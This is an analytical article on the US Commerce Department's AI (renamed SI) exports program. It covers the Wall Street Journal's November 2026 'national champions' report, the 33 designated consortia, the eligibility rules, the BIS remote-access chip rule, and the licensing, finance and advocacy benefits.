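# Reactions to the Trump administration's AI national champions plan

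## The November 2026 report and the export program behind it

The American AI Exports Program is a US Commerce Department program that promotes American artificial intelligence abroad. Companies offer complete AI systems for foreign customers, the department selects some of these offers, and US officials then help sell them. President Donald Trump ordered its creation in July 2025. In autumn 2026 the department renamed it the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). On November 16, 2026, the department announced its first selections, 33 offers led by 19 companies.

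The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration was about to name a group of AI "national champions". A national champion is a company that a government favors to help it beat foreign rivals. The standard example is Airbus, which several European governments backed against Boeing.

### What the Journal reported

The Journal published its story on Sunday, November 15. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) reports that people familiar with the plans told Journal reporters Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar that the administration would name more than two dozen US companies. The Journal identified five: the AI chip designer Nvidia, the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, and the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

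The administration wanted to persuade foreign governments and companies to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI, so it planned to bundle chips, models and other products into packages that would be easier for foreign customers to buy. China is also selling AI abroad. In October, Stan notes, Chinese state media said Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas.

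The Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would present the list, perhaps within a week, but that the timing could change. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive three days before the story appeared, and the Journal took the plan as a sign that the administration was continuing its technology strategy despite his departure.

All of this rested on unnamed sources. Reuters, whose short item ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, could not immediately verify it. (The "dozen" in that headline is a slip. The text has "more than two dozen".)

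### How the program works

The program covers "full-stack" AI, meaning everything a customer needs to run an AI system. The Commerce Department divides the stack into five layers: hardware such as chips, servers and data centers; tools for collecting and labeling data; AI models; security; and applications. For example, a health ministry that wants software to help doctors read X-rays needs machines to run it on, a way to clean and label the hospitals' images, a model, protection against intruders, and an application for the doctors to use. The department wants the ministry to find all of these in one American offer rather than shop for them separately.

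A consortium is a group of companies that applies to the program together. Under the department's rules in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, a consortium needs no particular legal form and has no minimum or maximum size, but for each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must be a member. A chip maker, a data firm, a model developer, a security firm and a software company could form one. A single company that covers all five layers could too, since one member may supply several.

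Every consortium has a lead company, which the department calls the "anchor member", that files the application and deals with the government. The lead company must have its main place of business in the United States and may not be a subsidiary of a foreign parent. A company may belong to several consortia and have a different role in each.

Each consortium offers buyers a package. For example, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the package from the consortium led by Salesforce runs on Salesforce's own cloud, uses Informatica to manage data, and supplies AI agents through a platform called Agentforce, with models from Salesforce and other developers. An application must specify at least one target country or region, but the companies need not have found a customer there. The department calls the collection of packages a "menu", which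 American commercial diplomats are to show to foreign buyers.

Designation is the Commerce Secretary's decision that a package serves the national interest and will receive federal support. Lutnick makes the decision in consultation with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The support includes advocacy, in which US officials and diplomats help a supplier win a foreign contract, for example by introducing it to a minister. It also includes faster handling of export licenses and referrals to federal sources of finance.

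Salesforce's package has a designation, but no foreign government has to buy it. The department also expressly declined in the Federal Register to guarantee financing, a license, or advocacy in any specific form.

An export license is government permission to send controlled technology to a given country or customer. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a data center in the Persian Gulf, for example, may need one from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. In November 2026, the department agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of advanced American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Designation can get a license application reviewed sooner, but officials may still reject it.

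### From the executive order to the first 33 packages

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on July 23, 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to promote full-stack AI packages abroad, both to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The White House released its broader AI Action Plan the same month, and the plan's hostility to regulation and "woke" AI got most of the press coverage. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin think tank GPPi, says the export program was "largely overlooked".

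The department announced the program's launch on October 21, the last of the 90 days the order allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a client note from the law firm Baker Botts. It had not yet set rules for entering the program. On October 28, it asked the public to comment on how the program should work, with a deadline of November 28 that it later extended to December 13 in a further Federal Register notice.

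The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a call for proposals on March 16 in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and applications opened on April 1. In a department statement that day, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of international trade, spoke of a global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the window closed on June 30, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), dated July 6.

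The department then took longer than it had planned. Its call for proposals allowed 14 business days to check that an application was complete and another 60 days to decide. For a complete application submitted on the last day, that meant a decision by about September 19. Companies that had applied in the spring waited until mid-November, some eight weeks after that date, for the first designations to be announced. The department had stated the review periods only as intentions, and it could ask applicants for clarification along the way.

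In the meantime the program's name changed, following an order of September 29. A week earlier its website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, still had "American AI Exports Program" at the top. The International Trade Administration's page *National SI Center* (2026) shows that by October 2 the department had also renamed the National AI Center, the office that receives the applications. The program's structure seems to have stayed the same, since the five layers Stan lists in November are the ones the department set out in April. Stan also gives the subject of the executive order as the export of the American "SI technology stack", where Trump's original title had "AI". Anyone looking for the program's history has to search under both names.

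On Monday, November 16, the department designated its first 33 packages. Each package is a consortium, not a single company. Early coverage left room for confusion on this point, but *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, made it clear. The 33 packages have only 19 lead companies because several companies lead more than one. If each package corresponds to one of the 78 applications, 45 applications remain. The department set no cap on the number of packages it could designate, and rejected applicants may revise their proposals and reapply.

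Along with the designations, the department announced a second application round starting November 30. The first 33 consortia are what the department calls "pre-set", meaning standing teams with a complete offer and no particular buyer. The new round is for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a specific foreign deal and which need to supply only the layers that deal requires. For example, if a foreign telephone company already owns a data center and wants only a model and security software for it, a consortium of two firms could supply both.

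### Are the champions and the designated packages the same list?

The Journal's sources expected an announcement within a week, and the designations of November 16 came the next day. These were probably part of the same undertaking as the plan the Journal described, but this is hard to confirm because the two lists can't be matched item by item. The champions are companies, while the designations apply to packages.

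The plan the Journal described fits the export program in both timing and purpose. Lutnick was to unveil the champions, and he also supplied the statement that accompanied the program's designations. The Journal described bundles of American chips and models for foreign buyers, and the program's packages are bundles of this kind. Most of the companies it named also appear in the designated packages, including Microsoft, which is a lead company.

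The plan's reported benefits also match the three that the export program's site advertises to consortia. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarizing the Journal's story in *特朗普政府拟推出AI“国家冠军”计划* (2026), listed what a champion would receive: faster export licenses, government help in foreign markets and access to federal financing. It attributed the list to the website that the Commerce Department had set up for the plan. 金融界 also wrote that the government had first announced the plan about a year earlier without naming any companies, which fairly describes the export program's launch in October 2025. It would be strange for one department to have prepared two schemes with the same purpose and benefits for the same week.

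The first point against this is that neither IANS nor Stan reports that the Commerce Department called anyone a national champion on November 16. A mundane explanation is that the phrase already has a meaning within the program, one close to the opposite of the Journal's.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented a "National Champions Initiative" at a summit in India in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Commerce Department would include *partner nations'* leading AI companies in the packages for their countries. The April rules made this a formal category, the "National Champion Enterprise", for a foreign company that, by special exception, supplies a package's AI models or the largest part of its hardware. The status applies only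 in the company's home market. An Indian developer could hold it in a package for India but not in one for Kenya, and Nvidia, as a U.S. company, could not hold it at all.

Officials had used the phrase for foreign firms for most of a year, so they had good reason not to apply it to a list of American ones in the announcement. Its absence there is therefore weak evidence that the Journal meant a different list. The Journal's sources may have taken the phrase from the program and applied it to American firms, but that is a guess.

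The Journal named Anthropic as a champion, although Anthropic leads none of the 33 packages. It could still take part in a package that another company leads, since the rules allow a company to join any number of consortia. The Journal's count of "more than two dozen" champions also exceeds the number of lead companies, which is 19. If the champions are the companies behind the designated packages, they must therefore include some of the partners. Alternatively, the sources may have been counting packages, or working from a draft that later changed.

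On November 19, three days after the designations, Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "are reportedly set to be named" champions. Read literally, this means the naming was still to come. But the article adds no new reporting and links back to Stan's November 16 write-up of the Journal's story. It shows that one journalist treated the designations and the naming of champions as separate, but it isn't evidence that officials did.

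The lack of a later announcement suggests, though not decisively, that there is only one list. The week that the Journal's sources had mentioned ended on November 22, and no separate naming of champions had been reported by early December. The department's other large announcement that month, the Qatar agreement, concerned a customer rather than a set of favored suppliers. A postponed ceremony remains possible, since the Journal had said that the date might move. Since November 16, companies have held places in designated packages, but the department has so far not given any of them the title "national champion," which is the Journal's description.

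### Reactions and earlier positions

Much has been written about the program, mostly before the November 2026 news. The department collected public comments in the last months of 2025, and trade associations, think tanks and law firms kept writing about the program through the summer of 2026. A direct reaction is a statement made on or after November 15, 2026 about the Journal's report or the designations. Earlier statements are easy to mistake for direct reactions because they often address the same issues.

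CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, sent comments to the department in December 2025, before the program had rules for applicants, before Kratsios announced a role for foreign champions, and before anyone knew which companies would apply. It could not have been approving or criticizing the choice that Lutnick made eleven months later. In those months, some of what CCIA was asked to comment on may have changed, as may its members' interests, depending on who won a designation.

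GPPi's article of August 20, 2026 is harder to classify. The rules were public and the 78 applications were in by then, so the article could analyze what the program, in nearly its present form, would mean for Europe. But the department had not yet selected anyone. Quoting the article under a November headline would suggest that a European institute had assessed the 33 packages. If a government or research group said nothing after November 15, filling the gap with an older quotation would also hide that fact about the response to the plan.

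Even a statement with the right date needs careful reading. When Salesforce confirmed its place in the program on November 19, it was reacting to its designation. The confirmation doesn't show whether the company wants to be a national champion or thinks the United States should have any.

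## Which companies were chosen, which were not, and what they said

The Commerce Department chose its first 33 packages by checking whether each proposal met a set of eligibility rules and then deciding whether supporting it would serve the national interest. It didn't rank the applicants against each other, so one company's designation didn't take a place from another. The number of packages a company leads also depends heavily on how many it proposed, which makes the results easy to misread.

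### Who could apply

The department set out the rules for the first round in April, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A lead company had to be based in the United States and affirm that it had experience doing business abroad and could manage delivery in several countries. A start-up with only American customers could therefore join a package but not lead one.

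Every package had to cover all five layers, even if buyers would want only some of them. A large cloud company could do this fairly easily because it already sold most of the layers, but a company that made only software for detecting tumors had to find partners for the other four before it could apply. The department eased this requirement slightly by promising to interpret the layers broadly.

The limits on foreign suppliers vary by layer. The department is strictest about companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

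| Layer | American share | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | American content should make up at least 51 percent of the value | The applicant must disclose any products they supply |
| Models | Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model | They may not own or control the company that owns the model |
| Data, security and applications | No minimum | They may not hold a majority stake in a member that supplies these layers |

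The department will presume, for example, that a package with $100 million worth of chips, servers and networking equipment has enough American content if at least $51 million of that value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Because the department assesses the hardware as a whole, a package with foreign-made chips can qualify if enough of its other equipment is American. Qualifying may still be difficult for packages built around the most advanced chips, which are expensive and come mostly from Taiwan.

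The 51 percent figure is also not a strict cutoff. The department may ask an applicant to change a package that falls short rather than reject it, and reaching 51 percent doesn't guarantee acceptance.

The rule for models is firmer. A French developer that keeps its model private can't supply the model layer of a package for Brazil, because the developer isn't American-owned. It could do so for France, under the exception for a partner country's own "national champion". But an American company may include a French open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in a package for Brazil if the American company deploys, secures and supports it.

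The department will not designate any package that includes a Chinese open-weight model, whoever runs it. It is less clear whether the ban applies when an American start-up retrains a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on medical records and offers the result under its own name. The ban covers models "developed by" Chinese companies, and the notice doesn't specify how much retraining would make the start-up the developer.

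The department also bars Chinese companies from being members, subcontractors or local partners in any layer, yet its hardware rule asks applicants to disclose Chinese products. Most likely, a package can include a Chinese-made cooling unit, for example, if the applicant discloses it, but a Chinese company cannot help build or run the system.

### How the department decided

The department assesses whether designating an eligible proposal would advance the national interest. After consulting the other departments involved, it considers whether the proposal meets the program's requirements, whether it would further the aims of Trump's executive order, whether it poses national security risks, and whether its cybersecurity meets American or comparable standards.

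The department has no scoring formula and can weigh these considerations differently for each proposal. According to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, the department did indicate that a proposal has a stronger case where there is clear demand and US officials could influence a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology. A package for an Indonesian telephone company that is considering Huawei would fit this description well. The department could still designate a package that does not fit it, such as one for a Canadian bank that already buys everything from Microsoft.

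The Department of Commerce has also published some reasons for rejecting a proposal. One is that the consortium can't affirm that it meets the ownership rules. Another is that someone associated with a member is under criminal investigation or indictment over compliance with export controls. A company could therefore lose its chance at designation over an investigation that never leads to a charge.

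The Commerce Secretary has a great deal of discretion. The department does not have to designate any proposal, and its notice to unsuccessful applicants need not explain the decision. They can reapply, but the rules provide no appeal, and little in the published procedure rules out favoritism.

The department committed to designating every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, with no cap. The Secretary doesn't have to reject AMD to help Nvidia, as he would if the program awarded a single contract. To show favoritism in this round, he would have to accept a weak proposal or reject a good one. Outsiders would need to see the proposals to detect either, and the department intends to keep the confidential business information in them private.

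### What the numbers mean

The department's published menu lists 33 packages. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, leads 11 of them and is a partner in four more. Nvidia leads only one, which includes more than 50 companies, and is a partner in ten others. OpenAI is the only company in its package. Anthropic leads none and is a partner in two.

I don't think the numbers support the conclusion that AMD did best and that the administration prefers it to Nvidia.

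A company that wants to sell in ten countries can submit one proposal for each country or a single proposal that covers all ten. If the department approves everything, the company will have ten entries on the menu in the first case and one in the second, for the same products and customers. The difference between AMD's 11 packages and Nvidia's one may reflect how the companies divided their proposals more than any judgment by the department.

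The remaining 22 packages are spread across the other 18 lead companies, so at least 14 of those companies lead just one.

Membership is also a poor guide to whose products are in a package, because only the largest supplier by value in each layer has to be a member. OpenAI is the sole member of its package, so it must be the largest supplier even of the hardware layer. That layer includes cloud services, so OpenAI can presumably count the computing capacity it sells along with its models. The chips that provide this capacity may well come from Nvidia or AMD, but supplying them would not put either company on the menu.

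AMD appears in 15 packages and Nvidia in 11, so at least seven list neither, even if the two never appear together. Some of those seven probably use AMD or Nvidia chips anyway. Anthropic's models could likewise reach buyers through a cloud company's package even if Anthropic isn't a member, provided that another member supplies more of the model layer than Anthropic does.

None of these counts measures sales. A package with no buyers counts as much as one that brings in billions of dollars, and Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD regardless of the 11 designations.

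The department's approval rate among the applications it has decided could be anywhere from 42 to 100 percent, assuming each of the 33 packages came from one application. The rate is 42 percent if the department has rejected the other 45 of the 78 applications, and 100 percent if it is still reviewing all of them.

More approvals may follow. In July the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to review every application fully, and Stan described the 33 as the "first group". The department has missed its 60-day target for at least some applications, so a long wait doesn't mean an application has been rejected.

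### Companies that don't lead a package

A company may be missing from the list of lead companies because it did not apply, its application is still under review, the department rejected it, or it chose to be a partner in someone else's package. The menu shows only the last of these.

Anthropic is a partner, but it may still have wanted to lead. One of the remaining 45 proposals could be its own.

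It is harder to tell from the coverage whether Google, Meta, xAI and Oracle were chosen. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) names four of the 19 lead companies: Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Because the article is about Indian American executives and Sundar Pichai runs Google, Google's absence is weak evidence that it does not lead a package. Google could still be a partner, and Nvidia's package alone has room for more than 50 companies.

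A company that is not on the menu has not necessarily lost anything. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the program as an addition to its existing help for exporters, and it can still support American companies outside the program. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and develops its own models, so it could plausibly cover all five layers alone. But it could also decide that it already has enough access to foreign governments without the program.

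Meta might have a different reason, since other companies can deploy its open-weight models without making it a partner. If an American company built a package around one of these models and provided the support for it, that company could be the main supplier of the model layer, and Meta might not be named.

If one of these companies turns out to be missing, that alone wouldn't show it was snubbed, because it may not have applied.

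### What the chosen companies said

Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that builds portable data centers, announced its selection on November 16, the day of the designations. It called itself a "priority team leader" in the program and "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". "Priority team leader" sounds grander than "anchor member", the term in the April rules. The other phrase uses "SI", the administration's new name for AI, and "Sovereign" adds a promise of national control, which would appeal to a government worried about depending on a foreign cloud.

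Salesforce confirmed its designation three days later. Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government cloud business, Missionforce, is leading its bid, so foreign public agencies are probably the customers it most wants. According to Stan, Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries and in all 15 US Cabinet departments. This is a good argument that Salesforce can deliver what it is offering. But it also means the company was selling to foreign governments long before its designation, so future sales to them won't necessarily be due to the program.

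AMD was in a similar position. In September, AMD, the networking company Cisco and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN announced that a system using AMD's chips was running in Saudi Arabia and already had customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). They plan to add up to 250 megawatts of capacity from 2027, and their joint venture aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The announcement came two months before the designations, so it isn't a reaction to them.

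Other lead companies work at different layers. Snowflake sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity, and Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services and business software. Leading a package lets each company build an offer around its own product. A foreign ministry that wants an AI system may then also buy Snowflake's database or Palo Alto's security software.

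Two announcements are too few to show what the 19 lead companies think, and both come from companies with an obvious reason to be pleased. A place on the menu suggests that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Cisco and IBM want help with foreign sales, but it isn't a statement from them. Anthropic's two partnerships suggest that it wants this help too, but they don't show whether it welcomes the label "national champion" or what it thinks of closer ties with the administration.

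### What share prices can show

Share prices on November 16 are a poor measure of how investors reacted to the plan. AI shares were already falling sharply when the Journal's story appeared, as Journal du Net's *L'administration Trump prévoit de désigner des entreprises d'IA comme champions nationaux* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia's investors were also still reacting to Huang's resignation.

On the same Monday, the Commerce Department's export control office filed a rule tightening controls on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain buyers with US headquarters. The rule also covers data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Investors in a chip maker therefore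 saw the government promise help with exports while making some of them harder.

Armada's release went out at 6:09 p.m. in New York, about two hours after the stock market closed. If the department also announced the designations late in the day, Monday's prices could reflect the Journal's report but not the list of packages.

Comparing Nvidia with AMD would remove some of this noise. Both sell AI chips, so the falling market and the new rule would affect both, but the Journal identified Nvidia, and not AMD, as a future champion. If Nvidia's shares did better than AMD's in Monday's early trading, the report might be the reason. But Nvidia had also just lost its chief executive of 33 years, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the report.

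### Earlier comments from trade associations

Two trade associations had commented on the program almost a year before the selection. In its December 2025 comments, CCIA emphasized the size of its members, which it said employ more than 1.6 million people in the United States and spend over $100 billion a year on research and development. It said all US businesses together spend more than $600 billion, so its members would account for roughly a sixth. These figures give the department a reason to listen to CCIA's members, but they don't help it decide which packages to support.

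SEMI, which represents companies in the semiconductor supply chain, submitted comments on December 13, 2025, the deadline. It described the program as a way to connect American companies with international buyers through "targeted government backing".

### What the second round offers

It isn't yet clear whether start-ups or open-weight developers have complained about the selection, though they would have grounds to. The first round favored companies that could supply five layers or assemble a team to do so, and it reserved the lead role for companies with experience abroad. Others can also sell an open-weight developer's model without making the developer a member.

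The second round removes the largest of these obstacles, because a consortium formed for a particular foreign deal doesn't need the full stack. Suppose an American start-up has a speech recognition model for Arabic, and a hospital group in Jordan wants to run it in a data center it already owns. In the first round, the start-up would have needed partners for hardware, data and security, even though the hospitals might not want to buy all of these. In the second, it could apply with the model and an application for the doctors.

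But the start-up needs the hospitals first. A first-round consortium could apply without a buyer and hope that American diplomats would find one, whereas a second-round consortium must begin with a specific opportunity, which is difficult for a small company with no foreign contacts. The new round helps companies that have a customer but lack a full stack, and does much less for companies that lack both.

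The Secretary still has discretion over both kinds of consortium. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that they go through the same selection process, with the same departments advising the Secretary. But the detailed limits in the April notice, including the 51 percent hardware test and the requirement that a lead company have experience abroad, were written for the first kind. The department left the rules for the second, deal-specific kind to later notices or guidance. A ban on Chinese models will probably stay, since one of the program's main purposes is to reduce reliance on AI from America's adversaries.

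The better option for an applicant among the remaining 45 depends on why it is still waiting. A company with an ownership problem would probably face the same objection in either round. A company whose proposal was weak in one layer could drop that layer and apply for the deal instead, if it has a buyer that doesn't need it.

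## What licensing priority, finance and government promotion give a chosen company

A designation guarantees a company little beyond eligibility for the program's benefits. Under the International Trade Administration's April rules, a designated package receives "one or more" of those benefits when US officials decide that this serves the national interest. One benefit is the chance to appear at program events, and a company that spent months assembling a consortium could receive only that.

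Most applicants presumably wanted faster export licenses, federal finance and help from diplomats. The Commerce Department handles licensing and promotion. Other agencies decide who gets finance, and they don't have to follow Commerce's choices.

### Priority review of export licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, decides whether a company may send advanced chips to a given buyer. For designated packages, it may move "linked" license applications up the queue and discuss a planned sale with the company in advance. "Linked" presumably means the application must concern a sale of the package. An application to sell the Nvidia consortium's package to a university in Thailand would then qualify, but one for an ordinary sale of Nvidia chips to a Thai distributor would not.

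The program may also save time because each consortium had to list the products, destinations and technical features likely to raise export control questions, even if it had no buyer yet. A licensing officer may therefore already know the equipment when the license application arrives, and can concentrate on the customer.

BIS does not promise approval or a deadline. With priority, an officer opens the file sooner, but the sale must still pass the same test. BIS normally consults the Departments of State, War and Energy on such applications, and a disagreement among them can easily last longer than the time priority saves. Officers can also ask who really owns the buyer, attach conditions or refuse, so if the buyer is a shell company with unclear owners, priority mostly means an earlier refusal.

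A license requirement can also appear after a sale. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026). The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. A foreign hospital whose software ran on one of those models would have lost that software overnight, and licensing priority at BIS would not have prevented the loss.

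An analysis in Lawfare the following month treated the episode as part of a wider pattern in which export policy swings between strict and lax, because strict controls cost American companies billions of dollars in Chinese sales and the government depends on those companies for its technological lead. Priority review is worth more to a company when policy is strict, and policy became considerably stricter in November.

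### The chip rule

The rule that BIS released alongside the designations runs to 132 pages and took effect on November 19.

The rule addresses a gap in the older controls, which restricted selling advanced chips but not renting them out. Since 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS repeated this in guidance on May 31, 2026, after questions about how Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained the chips. But BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't buy chips for its office in Malaysia could therefore rent the same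 chips from a Malaysian data center.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online store uses to suggest products.

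BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for an AI data center. Morrison Foerster points out that chips in data centers networked to work as one count toward the threshold together, so an operator can't stay under it by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings. The requirement also continues after delivery, so a data center that buys chips for local customers needs a license if it later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

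The rule's other main requirement is a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sold in these countries will end up somewhere else. The exception for US-headquartered companies also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in the United States, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

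For a shipment to Malaysia, the two requirements combine like this:

| Who receives the chips | Who uses the computing power | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company | Malaysian customers | Yes |
| A US cloud company | Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| A US cloud company | Chinese companies, above the threshold | Yes |
| A Malaysian company | Chinese companies, above the threshold | Yes, on both grounds |

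Eligibility for the exception doesn't depend on designation. A US cloud company qualifies whether or not Commerce has designated its package, and designation doesn't make a package going to a Malaysian owner eligible.

### Why more licensing makes priority worth more

Selling advanced chips to an ordinary Malaysian company did not require a license until November 19. Now that it does, BIS has license applications it can speed up.

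The queue will probably get longer too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS officers receive 100 chip applications a month and can finish 100. The new rule raises applications to 150 a month, and BIS hires nobody. After six months, 300 applications are waiting, and a new one will take three months to reach an officer. An application with priority still reaches an officer within days, so priority now saves nearly three months, whereas before the rule it saved almost no time.

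BIS has also made an early rush of license applications likely. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Some will drop those customers instead, but the rest will apply in the same weeks as the first designated consortia.

Priority is worth more when fewer companies have it. If 30 of those 150 monthly applications have priority, officers can deal with them right away. If 120 do, even those applications start to wait, and the other 30 may never reach the front of the queue. Nvidia and AMD both lead designated packages, and Nvidia's alone has more than 50 members. Priority may give neither company much advantage over the other, while leaving a small exporter without a designation noticeably worse off.

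Priority review still helps very little in much of the world. In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan, never enforced, to require licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Without that plan, an exporter generally needs no license to send chips to an ordinary buyer in a close ally such as South Korea or France. Priority review matters mainly for exports to the five newly covered countries and to places where the US government already required licenses, including the Gulf states.

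The evidence suggests that Commerce did not create the remote access rule in order to sell a way around it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Agencies don't usually advertise that someone else wrote their rules, so Commerce may not have wanted this one.

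Exporters have reason to be cautious, because the department that promises speed is not the only one with a say in how strict licensing should be.

### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says he stepped down after reports of affairs with employees and with a business associate from Megaspeed, a Chinese company. The associate reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are looking into this.

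Within a week, Nvidia lost its chief executive amid questions about where its chips had gone, the government tightened controls on diverted chips, and Nvidia received a promise of priority when it applies to export more. Most of the criticism concerned China policy rather than this promise.

On November 23, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote for the American Enterprise Institute in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington was "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Two days later, The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) argued in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* that an administration helps its competitor catch up when it relaxes chip restrictions on China. Both papers respond directly to the Nvidia affair, and neither argues against the export program. Someone could agree with both and still want American diplomats to help Nvidia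 sell in Brazil, since the program exists to win customers away from Chinese suppliers.

The designation itself seems to have drawn little comment, perhaps because the news about Huang was much bigger or because few people outside the industry knew that Nvidia led a package.

The Megaspeed affair could still affect the program, though more likely through individual licenses than through the rejection of a consortium. Commerce can reject a consortium over a criminal investigation into export controls, but the scrutiny by policymakers that Johnson reports isn't a criminal investigation. A licensing officer who has read about Megaspeed will probably look harder at the next unfamiliar buyer in Southeast Asia, and priority review doesn't protect Nvidia from that.

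### Referral for federal finance

The U.S. Department of Commerce says on the program's website that designated consortia get "priority access to federal financing". In its April notice, the department offers only "priority routing" of referrals, subject to each agency's legal powers and lending standards. The notice is the safer guide, because a referral only introduces a company to a lender, which can still turn it down.

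*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, a May 2026 critique by Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil in Just Security, names three agencies that could provide the support. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees commercial banks' loans to them. The US International Development Finance Corporation, which works mainly in developing countries, can lend, buy shares in a project and sell political risk insurance. This insurance pays out if, for example, a government seizes a data center or stops its owner from taking money out of the country. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for early work such as feasibility studies.

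A loan guarantee could help a chosen company win a sale by lowering the buyer's interest rate. If a telephone company in Kenya wanted to borrow $100 million to buy a package, banks might ask for 11 percent interest because they aren't sure it will repay. If the US government promised to cover most of the loss, a bank might lend at 8 percent, which would save the buyer about $3 million in the first year. That could easily decide the sale if a Chinese competitor were offering cheap state credit. The guarantee wouldn't help sell to a Canadian bank that can already borrow at low rates.

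The agency may refuse financing because the buyer is a poor credit risk or the project falls outside its mandate. AI hardware also ages quickly. A lender that would finance a power station for fifteen years may hesitate to finance chips for even seven, since by then they will be worth very little as collateral.

Companies without a designation can apply to the same agencies under the same standards, but a designated consortium gets a quicker introduction and perhaps a Commerce official who follows up.

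### Advocacy

The Commerce Department controls advocacy more fully than it does the other benefits. Its Advocacy Center, part of the International Trade Administration, works with commercial officers in American embassies. They can introduce a company to the right official, find out why a bid has stalled, or ask the ambassador to raise it with a minister. The department describes its National SI Center as the International Trade Administration's "primary national gateway" for these exports, which should at least give foreign buyers a clear point of contact.

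The department promises no particular form of advocacy, and it may support a competing consortium instead. With 33 packages on offer, consortia will often compete for the same customer. If AMD and Nvidia both bid for a data center in Jakarta, the embassy can urge the Indonesians to buy American, which helps both companies against Huawei but gives neither an advantage over the other.

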